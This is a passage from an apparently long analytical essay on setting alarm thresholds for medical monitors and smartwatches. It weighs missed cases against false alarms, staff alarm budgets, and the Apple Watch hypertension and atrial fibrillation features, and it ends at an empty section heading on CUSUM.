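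Smits objects that a doctor's view of the harms should not change with the base rate. An oncologist would hardly consider a missed lung cancer worse in a woman than in a man just because fewer women have the disease. He objects to using the rule by default but doesn't reject it altogether. Valuing a miss at many false alarms may be sensible when a condition is rare and an alarm only sends people to a doctor.

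Maximising accuracy, the share of people whom the monitor classifies correctly, treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. This sets the threshold probability at 50%, which makes little sense for most rare conditions. Among the 10,000 wearers, the monitor is 95% accurate at the middle threshold and 98.7% accurate at the higher one, but a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

Smits also warns against choosing the threshold with the highest odds ratio, which is the odds of an alarm in people with the condition divided by the odds in people without it. That rule tends to reward a test for whichever it does better on, sensitivity or specificity. In the 10,000-wearer example, it ranks the highest threshold first, the lowest second and the middle one last, which matches no row of the table.

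Some developers set a minimum for each measure before the study begins. Apple's goals were 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity, according to the PMDA. How often the alarms are right also depends on the base rate. A feature that only just met both goals would be right in 56% of its alarms at a base rate of 30%, but in 14% at a base rate of 5%.

### Where the harm ratio comes from

If good trials exist, a developer can calculate much of the ratio from outcomes. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth taking at a risk of 10% or more, because at 10% it prevents a heart attack in 1% of people, which equals the side effect rate. A drug that prevented 20% of heart attacks, with the same side effect rate, would be worth taking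 at a risk of 5% or more. A more effective treatment therefore justifies raising the alarm at a lower risk.

In the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, Sinclair, Cook and colleagues give a general formula in which the minimum risk that justifies treatment is 1 ÷ (N × R). R is the share of events that treatment prevents, and N is the largest number of people one would be willing to treat to prevent one event. The side effects, and how bad people think they are, determine N.

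The ARTESiA trial tested apixaban in people with short, silent episodes of atrial fibrillation. The drug prevented about 37% of strokes and other blocked arteries, and it caused roughly one extra major bleed for every 130 people treated for a year. If a bleed is as bad as a stroke, N is 130 and treatment is justified when the stroke risk is at least about 2.1% a year. If a stroke is twice as bad, N is 260 and the threshold is about 1%. ARTESiA's patients had a risk of 1.24% a year, so treating them is justified only if a stroke is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a bleed.

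Many hospital monitors predict an event that staff hope to prevent. *The threshold model revisited* points out that the original formula then counts outcomes twice, because the event is part of both the definition of the disease and the harm that treatment averts. A developer can avoid this by comparing how often the event occurs with and without treatment, as Sinclair and colleagues do.

If there are no trials, the developer can ask clinicians. Vickers and colleagues suggest starting with risks so extreme that the doctor has no doubt what to do, such as 2% and 98%, and moving inwards until the doctor is no longer sure. The developer can also ask how many tests are worth doing to find one case. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold probability of 10%, which means the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy.

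Answers differ even within one specialty. *A panel of kallikrein markers can reduce unnecessary biopsy for prostate cancer* uses risk thresholds from 10% to 40%, because few clinicians would do ten or more biopsies to find one cancer. Vickers and colleagues stop at 20% and consider it unreasonable to require a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. The ranges may differ partly because their example concerns only high-grade cancer, while the kallikrein paper refers to prostate cancer in general. Anyone who asks clinicians for a ratio should therefore specify what a correct alarm would find.

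Researchers have also asked the people who would receive the alarms how many false ones they would accept. In a survey of American women about mammography, 63% thought that 500 or more false positives for each life saved was reasonable, and 37% would tolerate 10,000 or more. The 76 women who had already had a false positive were just as tolerant, with 39% accepting 10,000 or more. Of all the women surveyed, 62% did not want to take false positives into account when deciding about screening.

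A developer needs to convert these answers before using them, because screening saves only some of the women whose cancer it finds. If it saves one in ten, 500 false positives per life saved means 50 per cancer found, which gives a threshold probability of about 2%. The more tolerant answer means 1,000 per cancer found, which gives a threshold of about 0.1%. The harm ratios for these two answers differ by a factor of 20.

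The survey probably overstates women's tolerance for false alarms. Only 8% of the women thought that mammography could harm a woman without breast cancer, so most gave no weight to harms that researchers have measured. False positives also put some women off later screening, which fits poorly with the views stated in the survey. A better survey would describe a typical false alarm, including the wait for the all-clear, before asking how many are acceptable.

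### The dispute over the hypertension threshold

Apple favoured specificity for its hypertension feature, which runs passively on a general consumer device. *From the Ward to the Wrist* (Handler, 2025) reports a Stanford talk in which Sumbul Desai, Apple's head of health, explained why. With so many users, false alarms can erode trust and flood clinics, so a notification should "really mean something". The feature misses some cases, but Desai considers it "better than zero" because most people with undiagnosed hypertension currently get no warning at all.

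Jordana Cohen, who led the analysis of the feature in *JAMA*, disagrees with this priority and told Healthcare Brew that, for hypertension, finding people who have it matters more than avoiding false alerts. The worst result of a false alarm is a blood pressure check, which people are supposed to have anyway. An editorial quoted in The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert* says people expect a screening test to be good at ruling a disease out, and concludes that the feature is not suitable for large-scale screening.

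The published figures suggest that Apple's choice is justified only if missing a case is at most about four times as bad as a needless check. Cohen's analysis implies that about 21% of the people who get no alarm have hypertension. If higher scores mean higher risk, people just below the threshold have a risk of at least 21%. Leaving them without an alarm makes sense only if the threshold probability is at least that high, which corresponds to a harm ratio of about four or less. A needless check usually means a week of cuff readings at home, while a correct alarm may find hypertension years earlier. Most people would probably put the ratio well above four, so by this simple calculation the critics are right.

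However, if a miss is worse than four needless checks, the same count would justify checking everyone whose watch sent no notification, as well as lowering the threshold. Guidelines already recommend regular checks for all adults, but many people ignore this advice. A notification may work better than general advice because few people get one. If the watch notified most of its wearers, they might treat the notification like any other health reminder.

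Jay Varma, a physician and epidemiologist, defends what he calls a "specificity-first" approach in *What the Apple Watch teaches public health about monitoring disease* (2025). He argues that missing some cases for a while is acceptable because hypertension develops slowly, a delay is rarely deadly, and the watch may detect the condition in a later month. These are good reasons to think that a miss does less harm than it seems. He also mentions that confirming an alert with a cuff is cheap, but that is a reason to tolerate more false alarms, because it reduces the harm of each one.

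The missed cases also tend to be milder. Of the 344 people with hypertension whom the watch missed in Apple's study, 214 had stage 1, so detecting the missed cases would help less, on average, than detecting the ones it caught.

Caspian Kuma Folmsbee, who works in primary care in Chicago, thinks the burden of a false alarm goes beyond an extra cuff reading. In *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?*, he imagines 10 million users, of whom 20% have undiagnosed hypertension. The watch would notify 1.46 million of them, 640,000 wrongly, and all would compete with acutely ill patients for appointments. He concludes that the feature's exact accuracy doesn't matter, which goes too far because accuracy determines how many of those appointments are useful. A week of normal home readings may make an appointment unnecessary, but only for wearers who have a cuff.

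The number of wearers does not by itself justify a higher or lower threshold. Doubling it doubles both correct and false alarms and leaves the harm ratio unchanged. Scale matters when each false alarm does more harm as the total number of alarms grows, as happens once clinics run out of appointments.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about facts that Apple could collect. Apple has published the feature's accuracy at only one threshold, so outsiders can't tell how many more cases a lower one would find. If a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 55% and cut specificity to 85%, then among 1,000 wearers, 30% of whom have hypertension, the watch would notify 41 more people with the condition and 51 more without it. That seems worthwhile if a false alarm leads only to a cuff reading. But if the extra false alarms reduced the share of people who respond to a notification from 60% to 45%, the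 watch would lead to no more diagnoses than before.

The FDA summary reports specificity over several months but gives no equivalent figure for sensitivity, so no public data test Varma's hope that the watch will later catch the cases it missed. A randomised trial could answer most of these questions together. Apple could assign consenting wearers to the current threshold or a lower one and follow them for a year, counting how many in each group had hypertension confirmed with a cuff and began treatment, how many appointments the notifications led to, and how many people turned the feature off. If the lower threshold led to many more treated cases and few extra appointments, Apple's main reasons for the current one would no longer hold.

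### Different harms, different groups

A single harm ratio ignores differences in how people weigh misses against false alarms. In the guide by Vickers and colleagues, a patient with school-age children accepts many needless biopsies to find a lethal cancer early, while an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures does not. These differences matter less if one option is best across the range of reasonable ratios. In the table, the higher threshold beats having no monitor in every row, so a buyer can choose the monitor without settling on a ratio. Choosing among the three thresholds still requires a narrower range of ratios.

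A developer has to weigh a week of worry against a stroke, even if some people object to putting them on the same scale, because choosing any threshold means accepting some number of false alarms for each miss it prevents. Smits makes the same point about any cut-off and adds that the exact ratio is often unnecessary if people can agree which error is more important to avoid. A developer who distrusts the arithmetic can show a panel of wearers and clinicians the raw numbers, such as 20 more people found and 396 more false alarms, and ask whether they would accept the trade-off.

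The sum also leaves out who bears the harm. Of the 10,000 wearers, 495 get a false alarm so that 90 others can benefit. Few people would object to this if the harm were only a cuff reading, but the objection would be serious if the alarm led straight to surgery.

One threshold can also treat groups unequally. The FDA summary calls the differences in the Apple feature's accuracy by age and weight clinically acceptable, because older and heavier people are at higher risk. But the same score can mean different risks at different ages. A score that doubles the odds of hypertension raises the estimated risk from 14% to about 25% for someone under 30, and from 45% to about 62% for someone aged 60 or over. With a single threshold on that score, the watch may notify a young wearer but not an older one whose risk is higher.

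A developer can correct this by including age in the risk score or by lowering the threshold for older people. Healthy older wearers, who already get more false alarms than younger ones, would then get even more. When the base rates differ this much, no threshold can equalise both the false-alarm rate and the risk at which people get an alarm. If the harms are similar in both groups, it is better to alert everyone at the same risk, because two people with the same chance of benefiting then receive the same message. The change plan the FDA cleared allows Apple to add demographic data to the model and alter the notification rules if tests show the new version performs no worse.

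Race is a harder case than age. Base rates differ between racial groups, but MedTech Dive attributes the gaps to social determinants of health, which vary widely within each group. A past blood pressure reading or a family history would probably predict an individual's risk better than race does.

Wearers could also choose the threshold themselves. The spread of answers in the mammography survey suggests that many would choose different thresholds, so a watch could offer two or three settings, each labelled with the expected number of false alarms per case found. The developer would have to validate every setting. The most sensitive one would need a limit, because a wearer may be happy to accept many false alarms, but each one that leads to an appointment also burdens the health system. Many people will never change the setting, so the developer still has to justify the default.

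## Keeping the number of alarms within what people can answer

In the formula for the threshold probability, the harm of a false alarm is a fixed number. That works while the people who answer alarms have time to spare. A needless check takes a free nurse a few minutes, but when several patients have alarms at once, it keeps the nurse from somebody who may be in danger. Nurses may also respond more slowly after many useless alarms. Each extra alarm therefore does more harm when there are already many, and a developer who weighs alarms one at a time will set the threshold too low.

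Suppose a hospital team can answer ten alarms a day in time to help. At a high threshold, the monitor raises ten alarms a day, of which three are right, and the team reaches all three patients. The developer then lowers the threshold, and the monitor raises 20 alarms a day, of which four are right. The team can still answer only ten. If its members can't tell which alarms are right, they reach two of the four patients on average, one fewer than before, even though the monitor detects one more. The formula would still easily justify the added alarms if a miss were as bad as 20 false alarms, because one in ten of the added alarms was right.

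*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) calls the benefit a model can achieve within such limits "realized net benefit". In one hypothetical example, a model picks patients for intensive care, but the unit has only three free beds, which lowers the realized net benefit. The hospital can recover part of the loss by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk, although each false alarm then carries a higher penalty.

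### Fixing the alarm burden first

A hospital can instead start from the number of alarms its staff can answer and choose the threshold to fit. *From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that the clinical team agree on this alarm budget before anyone trains the model. Its example is a 20-bed intensive-care unit where a model scores every patient six times a day, for a total of 120 scores. If 5% of the scores raise an alarm, staff get six alarms a day, and if only a fifth of those are right, about five need no action. Suppose the unit will accept at most two alarms a day and wants at least one in three to need action (a positive predictive value of at least 33%). Then no more than 1.7% of scores can exceed the threshold. If no threshold meets both limits on past patients' data, the unit needs a better model or more staff.

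With a single risk score, the lowest threshold that fits the alarm budget catches the most events. To choose between two scores, a buyer should compare their sensitivity at the same number of alarms. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* does this by matching its model to the number of alarms each rival score would raise. The buyer also has to check how each study counts alarms. That paper counts at most one per patient in every eight-hour block, so a patient with high scores all day adds three alarms, but would add only one under a limit of one per day.

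A limit on alarms has to cover all the alarms that reach the same people. In *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms*, Yuan, Kabir and colleagues (2025) built models that predict, before each cancer treatment, whether any of nine symptoms will get worse. The oncologists on the team thought they could handle alarms at 10% of treatments. But when each symptom had its own 10% limit, 35.7% of treatments had at least one alarm.

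The researchers then tried two ways of dividing a total alarm limit of 10% among the symptoms. The first gave each symptom an equal share, allowing alarms for it at 1.11% of treatments. The second used a single risk threshold of 41% for every symptom. This made the alarms for seven symptoms more reliable but produced none for nausea or anxiety, which worsened least often. A single threshold makes sense only if preventing each symptom does about the same amount of good.

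### A Korean hospital's thresholds compared

VC-MAES is a monitor that scores ward patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of a cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care. In *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of choosing its alarm threshold on records from 48,790 admissions to a 708-bed hospital. They tried Youden's index and the F1 score, which balances sensitivity against positive predictive value. They also tried a method based on workload, looking for a threshold that gave 3 to 10 alarms per 100 patient-days.

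| Method | Threshold | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Alarms per 100 patient-days | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | 15 | 78% | 1.2% | 19.2 | 255 minutes |
| Workload | 29 | 59% | 2.9% | 6.4 | 219 minutes |
| F1 score | 60 | 19% | 13.6% | 0.7 | 147 minutes |

On a ward of 30 patients, these thresholds would produce about six alarms a day, two a day and one every five days. Moving from Youden's threshold to the workload threshold cuts alarms by two-thirds and sensitivity by a quarter. The 36-minute drop in average warning time understates the loss, because the averages can't include patients whose scores never reached 29 and who therefore had no warning.

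The accuracy figures are based on time points rather than patients. The data contain 7,425 "events", but only 706 admissions included a cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care, so each of those admissions contributed about ten time points on average. If a patient's score passed the threshold at only one of ten time points, the patient would get an alarm, but the table would show nine misses. The share of patients who got some warning is therefore probably higher than 59%. Similarly, 2.9% is the share of high scores that came shortly before an event, which differs from the share of alarms that staff would have found to be right because the researchers counted at most one alarm per patient per day.

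Several of the authors work for AITRICS, the company that makes the monitor, so its lead over older scores needs checking. At almost the same alarm burden, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) had a sensitivity of 38%, but on a different set of time points. On time points where both scores were available, sensitivity was 52% for VC-MAES and 23% for NEWS, but VC-MAES also raised more alarms (9.7 per 100 patient-days, compared with 7.1 for NEWS), which accounts for some of the gap.

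The target of 3 to 10 alarms is a convention that Jang and colleagues took from three earlier papers. In one, Drew and colleagues counted alarms in intensive care. Another, *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* (Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues, 2020), is about a model that estimates, at admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. Neither setting is much like a ward where scores change through the day.

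The range also allows any threshold from 23 to 39, and sensitivity falls from 67% to 44% between them. Jang and colleagues chose 29 because it kept specificity just above 95%, but a hospital that can answer ten alarms per 100 patient-days would catch more with 23. Hospitals can find their own limit by measuring how long staff take to deal with an alarm and how much time they have for alarms on the busiest shift.

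### Three kinds of alarm for patients treated at home

Some hospitals treat acutely ill patients at home and monitor them remotely. *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026) compares three kinds of alarm on data from 526 such patients. The simplest went off when heart rate or breathing rate crossed a limit set by the clinical team, or when the patient fell. The other two were based on the NEWS early warning score and on a machine learning model that looked for unusual patterns in heart rate, breathing rate and activity. The researchers checked the health records to see which alarms matched a change in the patient's care. The table converts the study's hourly rates, and its last two columns are calculated from the first two.

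| Alarm | Alarms per 100 patient-days | Share that were useful | Useful alarms | Other alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 317 | 7.3% | 23 | 294 |
| Machine learning | 77 | 18.1% | 14 | 63 |
| NEWS | 12 | 24.7% | 3 | 9 |

NEWS alarms were right most often, but NEWS raised only 12 per 100 patient-days. The machine learning model raised 65 more, about one in six of which was useful. Fixed limits raised 240 more than the model, and about one in 26 of those was useful. A service with enough staff to answer 77 alarms per 100 patient-days could reasonably choose machine learning, while fixed limits would be hard to justify almost anywhere. The study doesn't show whether NEWS or the model is better for a service that can answer only 12, because it gives no result for the model at a threshold that strict. The model ranked patients by risk better than NEWS did (area under the curve 0.656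 against 0.578), but both figures are poor. Biofourmis, a remote-monitoring company, funded the work.

Developers have a lot of control over the number of alarms. In *Assessment of Remote Vital Sign Monitoring and Alarms*, Zahradka, Geoghan and colleagues (2022) varied the alarm rules, the frequency of readings and the smoothing, and got anywhere from 65 to 3,113 alarms from the same 76 patients' data.

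Developers can't judge a cut in alarms without also counting what the monitor now misses. Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home*, followed 98 Danish patients after they left hospital. Stricter rules about how abnormal a reading had to be, and for how long, cut the median number of alarms per patient per day from 74 to five. Three patients had a serious event during monitoring or within a day of its end. In the 24 hours before the event, the original rules produced 17, 22 and 34 alarms for these patients. The stricter rules produced none, three and eight, so one patient would have had no warning. Three patients are too few to show whether the stricter rules are safe.

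### The ECG recordings that smartwatch alarms call for

A watch maker can send millions of alarms without employing anybody to answer them, and the work goes to clinics. Johnson and colleagues estimated how much there would be if everyone with an irregular rhythm notification wore an ECG patch for a week:

560 million users × 0.8% notified × 7 days = 31 million days of recording

The 0.8% is the combined notification rate in the Apple and Fitbit heart studies, where people typically wore the device for four months. The calculation assumes that all watch users resemble those volunteers and that all 4.5 million people notified wear the patch. In the two studies, only about a fifth of those offered a patch returned one, which would reduce the total to about 7 million days. At the Huawei Heart Study's notification rate of 0.23%, the total would be 9 million days even if everyone notified wore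 the patch. But the total would keep growing after the first four months, and older users get far more notifications (3.1% of those aged 65 and over in the Apple study). The estimate therefore gives only a rough size for the problem.

Johnson and colleagues also expect the recordings to confirm 3.5 million cases of atrial fibrillation. That number doesn't fit their own figures, because the patches found atrial fibrillation in about a third of the people who returned them, and a third of 4.5 million is 1.5 million.

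They argue that clinics could make better use of the recording time by giving it to patients who have a medical reason for it. The number of cases found does not support this by itself, because a week of recording finds atrial fibrillation in 9–10% of unselected patients and 15–24% of people who have had a stroke, compared with a third of people after a watch alarm. Their case depends on how much each diagnosis benefits the patient. People who have had a stroke are at high risk of another, whereas the people diagnosed in the Apple study had an average age of 59, and many would not need anticoagulants.

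The paper suggests several ways to reduce the work. Clinics could offer recordings only to wearers at high risk of stroke or heart failure. The watch could ask the wearer to record an ECG on the spot, and software could forward only the abnormal ones. Software could also read the week-long recordings without a technician. In a study led by Johnson, such software was 14 times less likely than technicians to miss an important rhythm problem, but it would give about 8% of people a false positive over a week, compared with 3% for technicians. Using the software would save technicians' time but create more appointments for doctors, so it helps only where technicians are scarcer than doctors.

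### Ways to spend a fixed budget

The most direct way to limit alarms is to rank patients by risk and take the top few. *Beyond predictive metrics* simulates a provider who can help two patients a day and always picks the two with the highest risk who have not already had a turn. This keeps the workload constant, but the risk needed to be picked changes from day to day. On a quiet day the provider sees people who hardly need help, and on a bad day the third-sickest patient gets none. A fixed threshold keeps the required risk constant but lets the workload vary. At St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, a monitor called CHARTwatch sent an average of 2.6 alarms a day for 84 patients, but it sent none on about one day in ten and four or more on a quarter of days. Ranking suits work that staff can plan, such as follow-up calls, and setting a minimum risk keeps them from calling people who would not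 benefit. It doesn't suit emergencies, because patients would have to wait until the end of the day for the ranking.

*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how CHARTwatch also sorts patients into risk groups. Doctors and the nurse in charge get an immediate message when a patient is at high risk. Twice a day, the nurse in charge gets an email listing every patient's risk group, and uses it to assign the sickest patients to experienced nurses and avoid giving one nurse several of them. The palliative care team gets a daily list of patients newly at high risk.

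Clinicians had asked for no more than two false alarms for each true one, but in use there were nearly three. Of the patients who died or moved to intensive care, 56% had been in the high-risk group at some point and 42% had never been rated higher than medium. Because the system had tiers, the ratings of that 42% still influenced which nurse they got, whereas with only one kind of alarm their ratings would not have affected anyone's work.

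Tiers can leave each person with too few alarms. In a British heart-failure service described in *Use of CIED Generated Heart Failure Risk Score (HFRS) Alerts*, implanted devices produced about 184 high-risk alarms a year for 41 nurses, an average of fewer than five each. Some nurses forgot how the procedure worked and became reluctant to use the data.

A dedicated team avoids this by handling enough alarms to stay practised. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known example, run by Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system. Its monitor raises an alarm when a ward patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours reaches 8%. This produces about 2.9 alarms per 100 patient-days, with a sensitivity of 49%. The alarms go to nurses working remotely, not to ward staff. The remote nurses read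 the patient's record and, if concerned, contact a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor.

Kaiser paid for this capacity. According to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, each hospital needed 4.2 full-time rapid-response nurses, enough to keep one on duty around the clock. The nurses act on more than 90% of alarms within the three hours allowed. But fewer than two patients a day reached the threshold at an average hospital in the study, so a smaller hospital would pay nearly as much to answer fewer alarms. Escobar and colleagues concede that the approach may not be feasible for many hospitals.

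Unlike most studies, this one also checked whether the extra attention to patients with alarms harmed other patients. Among patients who had no alarm, deaths within 30 days were about as common with the system as without it (3% lower, with a plausible range from 7% lower to 2% higher).

Sending alarms to somebody else can also cause problems. In a Quebec programme for patients at home, some sites gave all the alarms to one nurse, and at others nurses covered for absent colleagues. One of these nurses, who got alarms for patients they had never met, said "I just did the bare minimum" (*Implementation of a Multidevice Telemonitoring Program for Home-Based Nursing Care in Quebec*). Kaiser's remote nurses don't know the patients either, but reading records is their whole job.

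Findings that can wait don't need an alarm. On a Dutch surgical ward, nurses checked the trends from 56 patients' wearable sensors six times a day, and doctors checked them once a day. *Feasibility of wireless continuous monitoring of vital signs without using alarms* reports that staff recognised all 17 worrying trends in time, although nurses recorded the check in only 80.5% of shifts. Seventeen is a small sample, and staff who missed one trend in six on average would still catch all 17 about 5% of the time.

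Whether batching is safe depends on the warning time. With a check every four hours, a patient waits two hours on average before anyone notices a change. That delay would use up more than half of the 219 minutes of warning in the Korean study, but it would matter much less with Kaiser's 12 hours and not at all for a watch that looks for high blood pressure.

### When staffing decides who is missed

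A limit on alarms can leave a patient without a warning because the hospital employs too few nurses, even though the patient's risk would be the same in a better-staffed hospital. This is a serious objection. But removing the limit would not solve the problem, because staff who get more alarms than they can answer ignore some of them. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, which examines the current version of NEWS in a British hospital, notes that ward staff are well known to leave some of its alerts unanswered, whether or not they should. With a limit, the choice of which alarms to omit is at least open and based on risk.

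Managers may come to treat the alarm budget as a medical judgement, when it only reflects how many alarms staff can answer. To prevent this, a hospital can calculate two thresholds, one from the harms of misses and false alarms and one from the workload. If the workload threshold is higher, patients whose risk falls between the two would benefit from an alarm but won't get one. The hospital can count these patients and work out what it would cost to include them.

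*Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* provides figures for weighing extra alarms against extra detections. On a 24-bed ward for older patients, adding an alarm for any single very abnormal vital sign would detect one more event every ten days and raise about 14 more alarms in that time. If each alarm takes a nurse 15 minutes, the ward would spend three and a half hours of nursing time to find one more patient in trouble. Many hospitals would consider that worthwhile, and a manager who decides against the added alarm has to say so openly.

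Some alarms should stay outside the budget. An alarm for a stopped heart, for example, should sound however many alarms the ward has already had that day. For less urgent alarms, it would be fairer to keep one threshold at all hours and have a remote team cover the night, as Kaiser does. If a hospital instead raised the threshold at night because fewer staff are on duty, a patient with a 10% risk would get a warning at noon but not at midnight.

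## Controlling false alarms when checking never stops

Most of the accuracy figures so far describe one check or one month of monitoring, but a watch checks its wearer for years. With one check a day and a specificity of 99.9%, a healthy wearer's chance of getting through a year without a false alarm is 0.999^365, or 69%. The other 31% of healthy wearers would get at least one. Reducing that share to 5% would require a daily specificity of 99.986%.

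This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a false alarm today doesn't change the chance of one next month. Real errors tend to repeat in the same people.

### How often errors fall on the same people

Apple's hypertension feature has a specificity of 92.3% over one 30-day window. If errors were independent between windows, 62% of wearers without hypertension would get at least one false alarm within 12 windows. The FDA summary describes a two-year study in which Apple analysed six separate windows for each of 187 people without hypertension, 121 of whom had normal blood pressure. The table compares the results with those expected if errors were independent.

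| Group | False alarm in one window | In six windows, if errors were independent | In six windows, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone without hypertension | 7.7% | 38% | 13.6% |
| Normal blood pressure only | 4.7% | 25% | 7.5% |

The study was small, but even the top of the plausible range for the whole group, 19.8%, is about half of 38%. Most of the people who got a false alarm got their first one in the first month, and the number of people getting their first tended to fall after that. The data roughly fit a simple pattern in which one wearer in ten has a score near the threshold and gets a false alarm in 70% of months, while the others get one in 0.8% of months. About 18% of wearers would then have had at least one false alarm after a year, though other patterns fit the data too.

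When a watch tends to repeat its results for the same person, fewer people get a false alarm, but some get one month after month. The repetition also limits what longer monitoring can add. The share of people with hypertension who get an alarm would have to rise from 41% in the first month to about 73% over six months for an alarm to stay as informative. If the watch keeps missing the same people, sensitivity will fall well short of 73%, and later alarms will be correct less often than early ones.

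### Averaging over a window

The hypertension feature's 30-day average reduces random error. If errors in single samples are independent, averaging 100 samples cuts the random error to a tenth, but it cannot remove an error that is the same in every sample. A healthy person whose pulse wave always resembles that of someone with hypertension will also have a high average, which is probably one reason the remaining errors repeat.

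Averaging also delays the alarm. Apple uses windows that do not overlap, so a change late in one window may not raise an alarm until the end of the next. For example, if a wearer's daily score jumps from 40 to 70 on day 21 and the threshold is 60, the average for days 1 to 30 is only 50. The alarm comes on day 60, 40 days after the change. This delay hardly matters for high blood pressure, but a long average can completely hide an episode of a condition that comes and goes, because an hour of abnormal rhythm is only a twenty-fourth of a day.

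### Requiring five irregular samples out of six

The Apple Watch's five-out-of-six check for an irregular rhythm is a persistence rule, which raises an alarm only if a suspicious result keeps recurring. The irregular samples must fall within 48 hours, according to *Using Apple Watch for Arrhythmia Detection* (Apple, 2020). Two regular samples end the series, and the watch goes back to checking every two hours.

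If 5% of samples from healthy people look irregular and the errors are independent, the chance of at least five errors in a set of six is

6 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95 + 0.05⁶ = 0.0000018

or about one in 560,000. Even if every two-hourly sample started a new set, fewer than 1% of healthy wearers would get a false alarm in a year. If the watch instead raised an alarm after any irregular sample, 46% would get one on the first day.

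But many errors have lasting causes. Ectopic beats (extra heartbeats that start outside the heart's normal pacemaker) make the pulse irregular, and a person who has many may have them all afternoon. The 5% error rate could come entirely from one person in ten, if half of that person's samples look irregular. The rule would then give a false alarm on 11% of that person's sets, or one set in 91 across the whole group.

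The evidence suggests that shared causes are common. *High Specificity Wearable Device With Photoplethysmography and Six-Lead Electrocardiography* cites a study of implanted heart monitors in which ectopic beats caused 52% of the false alarms. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports that in the Apple Heart Study, the positive predictive value was 71% for a single irregular sample and 84% for a notification. The gain would have been much larger if the errors were independent.

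The rule also misses short episodes. Johnson and colleagues calculated a 75-minute minimum by assuming that the watch waits for all six samples. *Rationale and design of a large-scale, app-based study to identify cardiac arrhythmias*, by Turakhia, Desai and colleagues, describes a notification after four confirmations of the first irregular sample, which could take as little as an hour at 15-minute intervals. But up to two hours can pass before that first sample. Even if the wearer sits still and the watch classifies every sample correctly, a two-hour episode has only a 50% chance of being detected, and an episode must last three hours for detection to be certain.

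*Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF* (Wasserlauf, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) compared the watch with implanted monitors in 30 people with known atrial fibrillation. The watch was off the wrist during 35 of the 70 episodes. It detected 21 of the other 35 and raised one false alarm. It detected 58% of the episodes that lasted between one and 12 hours, so length alone does not explain the misses.

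Fitbit chose a different rule, which raises an alarm after 11 irregular readings in a row (Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues, 2022, *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices*). Each reading covers five minutes and overlaps half of the one before, so the rule needs only 30 minutes of irregular pulse, but a single regular reading restarts the count. Of 225 people who got an alarm while wearing an ECG patch, 221 had atrial fibrillation at the time. The median longest episode was 11 hours among people who got an alarm during patch monitoring and 7 hours among everyone whose patch detected atrial fibrillation, so the rule mainly missed people with shorter episodes.

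### Rejecting poor signals

Both companies' watches discard samples taken while the wearer is moving, because movement disturbs the light sensor and can look like an irregular pulse. This greatly reduces monitoring time. Participants in the Fitbit study wore their devices for a median of 23 hours a day, but only about eight hours of data a day were usable, mostly from sleep. Among the people whose patch detected atrial fibrillation, 22% had it only while awake.

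An earlier experiment that Wasserlauf and colleagues describe shows that detecting more episodes can mean more false alarms. An experimental watch app read the heart rate every five seconds, whether or not the wearer was moving. It detected 96% of episodes lasting an hour or more, but only 40% of its alarms were correct. Apple's rule detected 60% of episodes, and 95% of its alarms were correct. The two systems also used different algorithms, so sampling explains only part of the difference.

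Software has to record a discarded sample as missing. If it counted the sample as regular, two arm movements could end a series of checks during an episode.

A weak signal can also cause a false alarm directly, because an implanted monitor that misses a heartbeat may record a pause in the heart's rhythm. Missed heartbeats accounted for 46.8% of the recorded pauses in an analysis by Implicity, a remote-monitoring company, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *New Study Uncovers Why False Positives Persist in AI-Equipped Implantable Cardiac Monitors* (2026). Arabia, Calvi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising implantable loop recorder alerts with artificial intelligence*, found that signal strength still affected false alarms after an AI filter had removed many of them, so placing the device well remains important.

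### Separate on and off levels, and quiet periods

A reading that hovers near a threshold can set off the same alarm many times. With a threshold of 120 beats a minute, pulse readings of 118, 121, 119, 122, 118 and 121 produce three alarms. If a monitor instead started the alarm above 120 and ended it only below 110, these readings would produce one. But a patient who settled at 115 would still have an active alarm, so a second rise to 125 would not raise a new one.

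A quiet period stops the monitor from raising more alarms of the same kind for a set time after the first. *Clinical practice of continuous rhythm monitoring after embolic stroke of undetermined source* shows how many alarms this could prevent. The 172 patients had monitors implanted after a stroke with no clear cause, and over a median of three and a half years the monitors sent 17,742 alarms for atrial fibrillation. Of these, 93% came after doctors had diagnosed the condition in that patient. Doctors used the later alarms to judge how much atrial fibrillation the patient had and to adjust treatment, but a weekly summary could probably serve that purpose.

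Turakhia and colleagues explain that the Apple Heart Study sent participants no more notifications after the first, although the watch kept recording. That may suit a study in which a doctor follows up the first notification, but under the same rule in ordinary use, a wearer who dismissed the first notification would never get another.

Quiet periods reduce the number of alarms per person, but they do not reduce the number of healthy people who get at least one. Quiet periods are also dangerous if the person's condition changes. An alarm for atrial fibrillation at 90 beats a minute should not silence a later one at 170, so a quiet period should end early if the readings get worse.

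### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

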